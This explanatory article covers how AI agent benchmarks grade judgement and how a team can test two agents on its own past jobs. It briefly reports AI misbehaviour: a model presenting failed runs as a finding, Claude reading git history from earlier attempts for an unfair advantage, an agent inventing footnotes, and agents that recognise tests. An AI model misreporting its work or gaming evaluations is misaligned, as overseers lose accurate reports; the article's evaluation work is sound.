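AA-Briefcase grades the same work with both a rubric and pairwise preference. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as product management and corporate strategy. The agent has to produce documents like financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the files contradict each other, and the people in them want different things.

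The agent can't ask any of these people a question, so AA-Briefcase tests whether it chooses sensibly on its own. Its standing instructions require it to record its assumptions in a summary that it submits with the work. An assumption that appears only in that summary probably earns no credit, because the rubric judge's instructions, which Artificial Analysis publishes, cover only the task, the criterion and the submitted files.

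The rubric checks whether the agent followed the instructions, found requirements scattered across the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. When the test appeared in June 2026, Fable 5 met more of these criteria than any other model, but met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

The 3% is less bad than it looks, because a model fails a task if it misses a single criterion. With ten independent criteria and a 66% chance of meeting each, a model would meet all ten less than 2% of the time. The 66.1% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2 in November is the share of criteria met, so readers can't compare it with the 3%.

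The June results also give a rough idea of how much of the difficulty came from evidence being scattered across files. For each criterion, Artificial Analysis worked out how many files an agent had to read to meet it. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Since they failed nearly half the criteria that did not depend on finding evidence in the files, a low score on AA-Briefcase is only partly evidence of trouble with ambiguity. Weaker models tended to miss files or submit nothing usable, while stronger ones more often submitted complete work that left out a requirement.

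A rubric can require the agent's plan to mention the finance director's objection, which rewards noticing the conflict between the two directors but not resolving it well. Or it can require the careful plan, which turns the rubric writer's preference into the right answer. Requiring the careful plan is fair if the files show that the company has already decided to put accuracy first. Otherwise, an agent could lose marks for a choice that half the board would have made.

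Some rubrics treat a priority as a veto instead of a weight. In Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, an agent earns credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on the whole task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and must stay true. A zero makes sense when an agent deletes the wrong customers, since finishing the phone numbers doesn't make up for that. The rule would work poorly for minor faults, because an agent that took a small risk for a large benefit would score the same as a reckless one.

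### When the rubric and the Elo rating disagree

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two submissions for the same task and picks the better one or calls a tie. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many such results into one scale. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Models with equal ratings have an even chance of winning a comparison, while a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000.

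The headline Elo for AA-Briefcase is a composite. One part comes from comparing the quality of the analysis and another from comparing presentation. The third part is the rubric result, which Artificial Analysis converts into imaginary matches between models. Anthropic printed both the rubric score and the composite in its November table:

| Model | Rubric criteria met | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
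| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 4.9 points on the rubric but trails it by 15 Elo points. Because the rubric result counts toward the Elo score, Opus 5.5 most likely won the comparisons of analysis or presentation by enough to offset Fable 5.2's rubric lead.

The reversal is small, though. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard had Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781. That 15-point lead corresponds to a 52% chance of winning, and the two scores' error ranges, about 11 points either way, overlap. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic left out of its table, was ahead of both at 1811. Effort mattered more than the choice between the two models, since Fable 5.2 dropped to 1676 at high effort instead of max.

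The rubric scores and Elo ratings diverge more clearly lower down the table. Gemini 4 Carbon, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are within 0.6 points of each other on the rubric, but their Elo ratings span 189 points. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon about three times in four. A reader who saw only one column could think either that the three models are equally good at this work or that Opus 5.5 is far better, depending on the column.

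Neither column is wrong. An accountant who needs every figure to be right should care more about the rubric, while a consultant who has to show a client the slides tomorrow might reasonably choose Opus 5.5. The comparison of analysis is the most relevant of the three parts to a judgement claim, because it is where the judge considers which work is more rigorous and better supported. Anthropic could make this row more useful by reporting that rating separately.

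Presentation should be considered separately because it seems to depend partly on whether a model checks how its work looks. In June, Fable 5 looked at an image of its own output an average of 21 times per task, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 12 times. The two tied for the highest presentation rating, although Fable 5 was ahead on both the rubric and analysis. Checking how a slide looks is good practice, but a model can do it diligently and still back the wrong director.

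Elo also gives no absolute standard. In June, Fable 5 had the highest rating but fell short of the full rubric on 97% of the tasks. One remedy is to compare the model's work with a person's instead of another model's, as OpenAI does in GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the leading results as of February. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with human experts and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by 74% to 71% if ties count as successes, but by 60% to 50% if only wins count. Anyone who quotes a preference rate should therefore state how ties were counted.

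### Would a client accept the work?

Judges on the Remote Labor Index compare an agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same freelance job, and decide whether a paying client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations and audio. Brand and Burnham count 240 projects, and the freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each.

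The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release passed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic's November table lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Out of 240 projects, those rates are 99, 51 and 50 accepted projects. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project.

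Part of the rise up to mid-2026 came from better conditions. In the original runs, agents had one hour per project and little useful software. The later runs allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications, and let Fable 5 use $150 of computing per project. The evaluators also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. It criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out. This is a sensible way to get good work, but a tester would have to remove the critic to find out whether a model can tell on its own that its work isn't good enough.

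The jump since then looks more like an improvement in the model, because Fable 5.1 has only 17.9% in the same November table. Readers should check the system card for who did the judging and whether a critic took part before relying on the 41.3%.

Asking whether a client would accept the work can expose faults that a glance would miss. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to come from was crude and had no textures. In another, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but gave the stone simple rounded prongs that a jeweller wouldn't consider professional. The Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's pieces in its announcement and wrote that a client would accept none of them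 as finished.

However, the judges aren't the clients who originally paid. They are told to judge as a reasonable client would, but Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how the evaluators help them do this instead of judging by appearances. A real client would also have a budget, a deadline and a boss, and might prefer a slightly worse ring today to a perfect one next week.

Brand and Burnham's main reservation, that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, matters more for a judgement claim. Reviewers checked that each project's instructions and materials were complete. The agent gets one brief and the necessary files, with no company policy or earlier decisions to keep in mind. It has to make many design choices but rarely has to choose between two people who want different things. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is strong evidence that it can do professional work from a complete brief,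 but much weaker evidence that it can manage when the brief is incomplete or the client is undecided.

### Letting a model do the grading

People are slow and expensive judges, so evaluators often use a model instead. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge work on the Remote Labor Index. The agent opened both pieces of work in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of the work from four earlier models, and the evaluators adjusted the agent until it accepted about the same share. They then ran it on two newer models.

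| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge overstated the results by a factor of two to three, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. For GPT-5.5, it must have accepted at least 28 projects that people had rejected. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect its shapes to discover that the bathroom picture was fake. Agents are still poor at operating 3D software, so the judge had the same weakness as the agents it was grading. On DRACO, the test of research reports, changing the judge also affected the percentages much more than the ranking.

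Model judges may also favour work that resembles their own. Artificial Analysis tries to limit this on AA-Briefcase by drawing each judge from a panel of one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini model. This reduces any bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the Claude judge picked Claude's work 60% of the time when it was no better than a rival's, and the other two judges were neutral. Claude would win 53% of those comparisons, which is worth about 23 Elo points. A bias of that size couldn't explain the 189-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and it should affect Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 about equally. But it could easily reverse a close result between two companies.

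Only one judge from the panel decides each comparison, so the verdict doesn't show whether the others would have agreed. Artificial Analysis handles this better in its version of Harvey's legal tasks, where all three judges grade every piece of work. A task's score is the share of judges who found that the work met every criterion. If one of the three passes a contract review, the score is a third, and readers can see from the individual task scores where the judges disagreed.

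The legal test also compares each piece of work with its source documents and scores it zero if it contains any serious fabrication. By contrast, AA-Briefcase's rubric judge doesn't receive the source files, and its instructions are not to fail a citation merely because the judge can't check it. An agent could invent a precise-looking reference to an email and lose no points, unless the criterion states what the email says.

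RAND, a research organisation, compared several ways of grading with AI and found that giving the model a single complete rubric reduced grading errors the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. In several cases, the model using the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

AA-Briefcase has its judges mark one criterion at a time. This is probably harmless for a narrow question, such as whether a forecast uses the right exchange rate, but it is a weakness when grading trade-offs. If an agent chooses a slower, more careful plan, it will be marked down for speed and up for accuracy, but no judge will consider whether the agent was right to give up speed for accuracy.

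### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's tasks, by the same standard it applies to staff. The idea goes back to February 2026, when the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks need quick automatic grading, which restricts them to tidy tasks with clear endings. Ho proposed giving up some rigour for realism.

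One of Ho's tasks bears directly on the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 needs no hand-holding. He gave the model the results of a survey of AI forecasts and asked it to write an article about them, with Epoch's earlier articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions, and explained one result with reasons Ho could find no support for. He gave the model about forty comments over two rounds, which fixed some faults, but new ones appeared, and he thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. Although this is one article, judged by the person who wrote the original, forty comments is a lot of hand-holding.

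By October, Epoch had expanded the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning research. Each of the six models got roughly the information a new employee would have, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

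In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score models by the percentage of rubric items they meet, where 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because they may have met the easier items.

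In two of the October failures, the technical work was mostly sound but the judgement was poor. In the first, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the unanswered runs as an important finding about what the models could do. Astra would have received full marks under a rubric that covered only whether it ran the experiment and reported its findings.

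Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics and had to design a new one. Its chart was cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer, given the same task, made a simple one. Each fact in the cluttered chart may have been worth including, but the designer understood the trade-off, which is that every addition makes the rest harder to read.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported the next round on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so a buyer relying on the index would have expected no difference between them. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor in analysing a data centre, so whether a model is good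 enough depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired.

On the research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is relevant to Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 questions and verifies its own work, because an agent can check every calculation in a report and still misjudge whether the report is any good. The preference may also explain why the critic helped on the Remote Labor Index, where a separate agent questioned the work.

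With so few tasks, the size of Fable 5.2's lead is uncertain. Suppose the test had 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The 95% interval for the 17-point lead would then run from about 4 to 30 points. All the tasks also come from Epoch, which has its own taste in charts and prose, and another employer might have accepted some of the work it rejected. But because the tasks are Epoch's own, its graders know exactly what they would do with the result, while an outside judge of somebody else's ring design can only imagine it.

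### Judging research

Research involves some of the hardest trade-offs, because nobody knows beforehand which idea will work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Using unpublished questions was a good choice because the agents couldn't have remembered the answers. Few people could judge the results better than researchers who had worked on the same problem, but those researchers had their own solution in mind and may have judged a different one too harshly. Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often agents fail. Even if experts would accept 70% of such work, they would reject both pieces 9% of the time.

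*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The score is how often its choice matches the experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

People match the labels on only about three pairs in four, which shows how much room there is for honest disagreement. A model that missed a quarter of the pairs might therefore be as good a judge as a person, and nobody should expect a score of 100%. The best model scored 60%, which is 10 points above guessing, while the human level is 27 points above. Even that 10-point gain is uncertain, because the 95% interval for 60% on 92 pairs runs from 50% to 70%, and the top score among several models will be partly luck.

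In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so a score a little below half is consistent with guessing and doesn't show that models lose their taste as they get better at everything else. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take about 370 pairs. Until somebody collects them, there is no good evidence that leading models can choose between research proposals as well as experts do, and evaluators who use those models to grade open-ended research should first compare the models' verdicts with those of people in the field.

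## Running a test on your own work

A team thinking of switching from one agent to another can test both on jobs it has already finished. The team knows how those jobs turned out, and if it never published them, neither model is likely to have memorised the answers. The procedure below uses 60 jobs. Each model does every job three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,080 runs (60 jobs × 3 repeats × 3 conditions × 2 models).

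Sixty jobs is a compromise. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Small effects take more tasks to detect, and two leading models may differ only a little, so 60 jobs is close to the minimum.

### Choosing the jobs

The team should draw the jobs at random from the past year's work. Anthropic's advice to start from real failures suits a company improving one agent, but it would bias a comparison of two. Jobs that went wrong under the current model are mostly jobs that model does badly, while jobs the new model does badly would enter the sample only by chance.

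The sample should include easy tasks too, because a team deciding what to hand over needs to know which tasks a model can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's test of its own work because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but it also helps explain why Hong reported in November that no model met the employee standard on any task.

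For each job, the team collects the original request, the files as they stood that day, the result the customer or manager accepted, and any later messages. If the current model did the original job, the accepted result will resemble its work, so graders should judge whether a new result is acceptable, not whether it matches the accepted one.

The agents should work on copies of your work. When Anson Ho of Epoch AI had ChatGPT's agent transfer an article to the newsletter platform Substack, it made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, which would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

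### Writing and labelling the gaps

The later messages are the best source of gaps because they contain what somebody forgot to mention at first. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 code editor sessions in which developers rarely specified a task up front and refined their requests as they went. The version with gaps can therefore often be the customer's first message, unchanged. The full version adds everything people supplied afterwards.

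Somebody then labels each gap. The manager's customer list could contain all three kinds:

| Label | Example | How to check the label | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the files | How to merge duplicates, which the notes from the last move explain | A colleague who didn't work on the job finds the answer in 15 minutes | Looks it up |
| Answerable only by a person | Whether to delete customers who have bought nothing since 2019 | The same colleague can't find it, and several colleagues guess differently | Asks |
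| Harmless | What to call the summary file | The manager would accept any sensible choice | Picks one and carries on |

Every job in the test needs at least one gap that only a person can fill. Otherwise, a capable agent could finish the job alone, so letting it ask questions in a second set of runs would add little.

*HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) has a record for each gap, in a format that a team can copy. Each record holds an identifier, the type of gap, a description, the exact answer and several ways an agent might phrase the question. The team should add its own label and an estimate of how much harm a wrong guess would do.

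Removing a sentence from the request doesn't always remove the information. Huang and colleagues compared the requests, tool names, tool descriptions and error messages in the full and altered versions of their tasks to see what an agent could still learn. They also kept their notes on the changes outside the agent's workspace. If a team saves its list of removed details in the project folder, the agent can read them there.

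### Running the three conditions

The agent does each job with full information, with gaps and nobody to ask, and with gaps and somebody to ask.

The agent should still be able to ask questions in the full-information runs, even though none are needed. When Anthropic taught Claude to search the web, it learned to test for searching too much as well as too little. A test that only rewards searching can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team included questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

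A colleague or another model can answer the questions, using only the record of gaps. If the answer isn't in the record, they should reply "I don't know". Whoever answers shouldn't know which model a question came from, since it is easy to be slightly more helpful to the one you hope will do better.

Each run has to start from a clean copy. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier attempts. In this test, a leftover folder could contain the manager's reply from the previous run, and an agent that read it would appear to have guessed well.

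Three runs per condition show whether the agent behaves the same way each time. Mercor (2026), a company that builds tests of professional work, found tasks on which a model searched for the missing information and made sense of confusing messages in one run, but in another run didn't look for it. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model in Mercor's test, but solved only 56.3% of the tasks every time in four runs.

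If 1,080 runs is too many, the team should cut repeats before cutting jobs. Running each job once per condition takes 360 runs and still covers all 60 jobs.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

Before the first run, the team writes down the harness and its version, the effort level, the standing instructions, the tools, and the time and spending limits. It also agrees to repeat any run in which a server crashes, whichever model is being tested, and to count a run as failed if the agent gets stuck. The team should alternate runs of the two models over the same days, in case a vendor changes something partway through.

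The test should use the same harness the staff will use, including the same way for the model to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues found that agents used an added question tool much more effectively than the one built into their product. In Codex, GPT-5.5 also explored more before asking than it did in the research harness SWE-agent. A team that adds a question tool for the test and leaves it out afterwards will measure behaviour its staff never see.

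Results can depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Codex rose from 7% to 53% on HiL-Bench when the instructions told it that it would fail if it didn't ask. If the team tries ten wordings on the 60 jobs and reports only the best result, that result will partly reflect how many wordings it tried. The comparison can also favour the current model, because the team may have spent months adapting its instructions to that model. The remedy is to set aside ten practice jobs, spend the same number of hours adjusting the instructions for each model on those jobs, and then leave the instructions unchanged.

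Before it sees the results, the team also has to write down which result would change its decision, because a standard set in advance is much harder to adjust to suit the results. It might agree to switch if the new model finishes at least six more of the 60 jobs than the current model when the instructions have gaps and it can ask questions, breaks no more limits, and takes up no more staff time. Ho did something similar in February. He counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result, and gave a model a 5% chance of writing his article to that standard by the end of 2026, even with two rounds of comments.

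### What to score

| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the team would use the result without repairing it |
| Compliance | Whether the agent stayed within its limits, including any the altered instructions omit |
| Useful questions | Questions about a gap that only a person can fill, if they come before the agent acts on a guess |
| Useless questions | Questions about harmless gaps, or about anything the files or instructions answer |
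| Stated assumptions | The share of the agent's guesses that it discloses in its final report |
| Human minutes | Time spent answering, checking and repairing, but not grading |
| Cost | What the vendor charges, including failed runs |

Anthropic advises against grading the steps an agent takes, since agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. That is right for judging the outcome, but checking compliance and counting questions requires reading the log. For example, an agent can produce a perfect customer list after reading the payroll folder, and only the log will show that it did. To count questions, a small team can use the same rule as Huang and colleagues, who included only explicit requests to a person for information or permission and left out the agent's checks of its own work.

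Graders shouldn't know which model did the work, so somebody has to remove model names from reports and file histories before grading starts. At ten minutes each, grading 1,080 runs would take 180 hours. If a program can check most outcomes, people can concentrate on one run of each job by each model in the condition with gaps and questions, which is 120 runs, or 20 hours.

Two people should independently grade the same sample of about 30 runs. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would reach the same verdict on their own. This applies even to a deliberately vague task, because the graders must know what the manager wants whether or not the agent does.

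The percentage of runs on which two graders agree can overstate their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose they agree on 27 of 30 runs, or 90%. If each passes half the runs, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which is good. If each passes 90% of the runs, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. With a kappa that low, the graders should discuss the runs they disagreed on, rewrite the standard and grade a fresh sample.

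### How much of the loss an agent recovers

Here are invented results for the two models:

| Invented results | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 75% | 80% |
| Gaps, nobody to ask | 5% | 5% |
| Gaps, somebody to ask | 35% | 50% |
| Loss recovered by asking | 43% | 60% |

The gaps lowered the new model's success from 80% to 5%, a loss of 75 points. With somebody to ask, it reached 50% and so won back 45 of them. The recovery ratio is

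(success with asking − success without asking) / (success with full information − success without asking) = (50 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 60%

The same calculation for the current model gives 30/70, or 43%. Most of the new model's 15-point lead comes from how it handles missing details, since it leads by only 5 points when the instructions are complete.

The ratio corrects for general skill, so it has to be reported with the success rates. A model that scored 60% with full information, 5% without asking and 38% with asking would also have recovered 60% of its loss, but it would finish far fewer jobs. The ratio becomes unstable when missing information lowers success only slightly. If success falls only from 80% to 74%, a difference of one or two jobs can move the ratio from zero to 50%.

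The margin of error is also wide with only 60 jobs. With one run per condition and independent results, the 95% interval around 60% would run from about 41% to 79%. Three runs per condition narrow it somewhat. For a better interval, the team can have a program draw 60 jobs at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ratio. After a thousand repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results.

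You can also calculate the ratio from published results. Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost none of the HiL-Bench tasks when it had nobody to ask. It recovered about 40% of its loss on the database tasks (38 of 91 points) and about a sixth on the software tasks (12 of 69) by asking questions.

Better results don't always save much time. Suppose the current model asks 1.5 questions per job and the new one asks 3, each question takes five minutes, and a failed job takes an hour to repair. The current model then uses 46.5 minutes of staff time per job and the new one uses 45, a saving of only 1.5 minutes.

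### Whether the new model is really better

Both models do the same jobs, so the fairest way to compare them is job by job. Before the test starts, the team picks one run per job and model, such as the first, in the condition with gaps and questions. This prevents the team from choosing flattering runs afterwards.

Suppose the designated runs match the averages in the invented table, so the new model succeeds on 30 jobs and the current one on 21:

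| | Current model succeeds | Current model fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model succeeds | 16 | 14 |
| New model fails | 5 | 25 |

The 41 jobs on which both succeed or both fail don't help to choose between them. On the other 19, the new model wins 14 and the current one 5. If the models were equally good, each of these 19 jobs would be like a coin toss. An exact sign test works out how often 19 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 5, in either direction:

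p = 2 × [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + … + C(19,5)] / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 16,664 / 524,288 ≈ 0.06

C(19,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k heads in 19 tosses. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The chance that the models are equally good is a different figure, which also depends on what else the team knows about them.

The result suggests that the new model is better. A 15-point lead would matter a great deal in practice, and the new model won 14 of the 19 jobs that separated the two. But the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 49% to 91%, which includes the 50% expected if the models were equal, so they could still be equal. A test this small also often misses real differences. If the new model truly won 14 of every 19 such jobs, a test with 19 of them would give a p below 0.05 only about 41% of the time.

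If 60 more jobs followed the same pattern, the new model would win 28 to 10, and p would be about 0.005. If its lead shrank to 24 against 14, p would be about 0.14, which would suggest that luck helped it in the first batch. Doubling the number of jobs would raise the chance of detecting a true advantage of this size from 41% to about 80%. The team should fix the size of the second batch in advance. If it keeps adding five jobs and checking until p falls below 0.05, it will eventually report a false difference between many pairs of identical models.

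The test should also have one main score. With seven independent scores and no real difference on any of them, there is a 30% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05.

Using only the designated run discards two-thirds of the data. A team with someone who can program can instead calculate each model's success rate over the three runs of a job and subtract one rate from the other. It can then average these differences across jobs and compare the result with the averages it gets when it randomly swaps the model labels within each job. This uses every run but still counts each job as one piece of evidence.

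Whether 0.06 is good enough depends on how hard the decision is to reverse. Switching is reasonable if the team can switch back in an afternoon. If switching means signing a three-year contract, another 60 jobs are worth running first.

### How such a test goes wrong

| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An answer remains in the files | The agent often succeeds with nobody to ask, and its log shows where it found the answer | Remove the answer, or relabel the gap |
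| The instructions tell the agent to ask | It asks as much on complete jobs as on jobs with gaps | Use the everyday instructions |
| The simulated user says too much | One vague question brings several answers | Read a sample of replies and limit them to what the agent asked |
| The jobs are too easy | Both models succeed nearly always, even with gaps | Add gaps that matter more |
| The agent recognises a test | Its reasoning mentions one, or it behaves worse in real use | Use real names and ordinary clutter, and check against real use |
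| Staff quietly help | Files change without any action by the agent | Lock the folder and log every message |

A faulty marking scheme can make a model look weaker than it is. Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench before an Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Anthropic also describes a fault in tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tasks asked agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. In a test of judgement, a fault like this would give the better model the lower score.

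The best protection is to read the logs, especially for jobs that both models fail every time with full information. After six failures out of six, it is usually worth checking the job itself before blaming the models.

Staff interference can lower a score as well as raise it. *SWE-Touch* (2026) had simulated users change the code while an agent was working on it. When the changes conflicted with the task and nobody mentioned them, every model in that comparison had a success rate 1.0 to 9.5 points lower. Small edits that went in the right direction without solving the task made almost no difference on average. A colleague's spelling fix during a run is therefore probably harmless, but reorganising the customer folder may spoil the run.

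### Measuring after the switch

A test on old jobs can't show how people will work with the new agent, so the team should keep measuring once it is in use. Useful measures include interruptions, corrections, minutes spent on rework, and changes that someone later reverses.

A test that counts user pushback needs to define it. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, separates three kinds. A user corrects the agent by pointing out that it misunderstood or got something wrong, interrupts it by stopping it before it finishes, and redirects it by changing the approach because of what it did. Answering the agent's question or supplying information it couldn't have had doesn't count as pushback. This matters when testing a claim about judgement, because otherwise an agent that asked a good question would be penalised whenever the user answered.

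Published figures give a rough idea of what to expect, although they don't all agree. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let it act without approving each step also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving every action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Staff who start interrupting a new agent more often may just be getting used to it.

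The reasons users interrupt an agent are more informative than the interruption rate. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Only the first two groups suggest a problem with the agent, and missing context may be the user's fault. A team can ask staff to pick a reason from a short list each time they interrupt.

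Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that interruptions were more common than requests for clarification in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users pushed back on about half of all turns if corrections, rejections and reports of failure are also counted.

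Differences between the two samples could explain some of the gap. Anthropic's sample covered a broad range of Claude Code users, but for privacy reasons it couldn't read the sessions and had Claude classify them. Baumann and colleagues could read theirs, but their volunteers were early adopters who may be fussier than most users. Neither study can show whether the questions came at the right moments, as Anthropic points out. Outside figures are therefore a poor target, and a team should compare the new agent with its own records of the old one.

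Even a trend within one company is hard to attribute to a particular model. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Opus 4.5 came out only in late November, and the product, the staff's habits and the work they attempted may all have changed over those months.

A change in settings can also make results from before and after it incomparable. An automatic check began to replace manual approval by default on most plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A team that counted manual approvals would have seen a steep fall that month without any change in the model's judgement.

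Counting interruptions per finished job, rather than per turn, avoids penalising an agent for finishing in fewer turns. Suppose the old agent needs 80 turns for a job and staff interrupt it four times, while the new one needs 30 turns and staff interrupt it three times. The rate per turn has doubled from 5% to 10%, even though staff interrupted the new agent one time fewer.

For programming work, a common measure is the share of the agent's code that survives into the version people keep. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of everything the agents wrote survived, or 65.4% excluding code that the agents themselves replaced. In an earlier release of the same dataset, with 6,000 sessions, the figure was 44%, so anyone quoting it should name the release.

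A high survival rate doesn't prove that the work is good. Users kept 65.0% of the code from sessions where agents wrote virtually all of it, compared with 55.9% when users and agents shared the writing. Yet the sessions where agents wrote virtually everything introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line. Users may have kept more because they looked less closely. Because users can miss problems, the team should wait about a month before counting reversed changes, and have someone inspect a random sample of work that nobody complained about.

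The fairest field comparison is to run both agents for a while and assign each new job at random, which prevents staff from giving the hard jobs to the agent they trust. If staff have to reverse 10% of the old agent's jobs and only 5% of the new one's, the team would need more than 400 jobs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small team may need a year to collect that many. Recording the minutes of rework on each job usually gives an answer sooner, because every job supplies a number rather than a yes or no. A single serious breach, such as an agent deleting old customer records without asking, is reason enough to restrict that agent's permissions at once.
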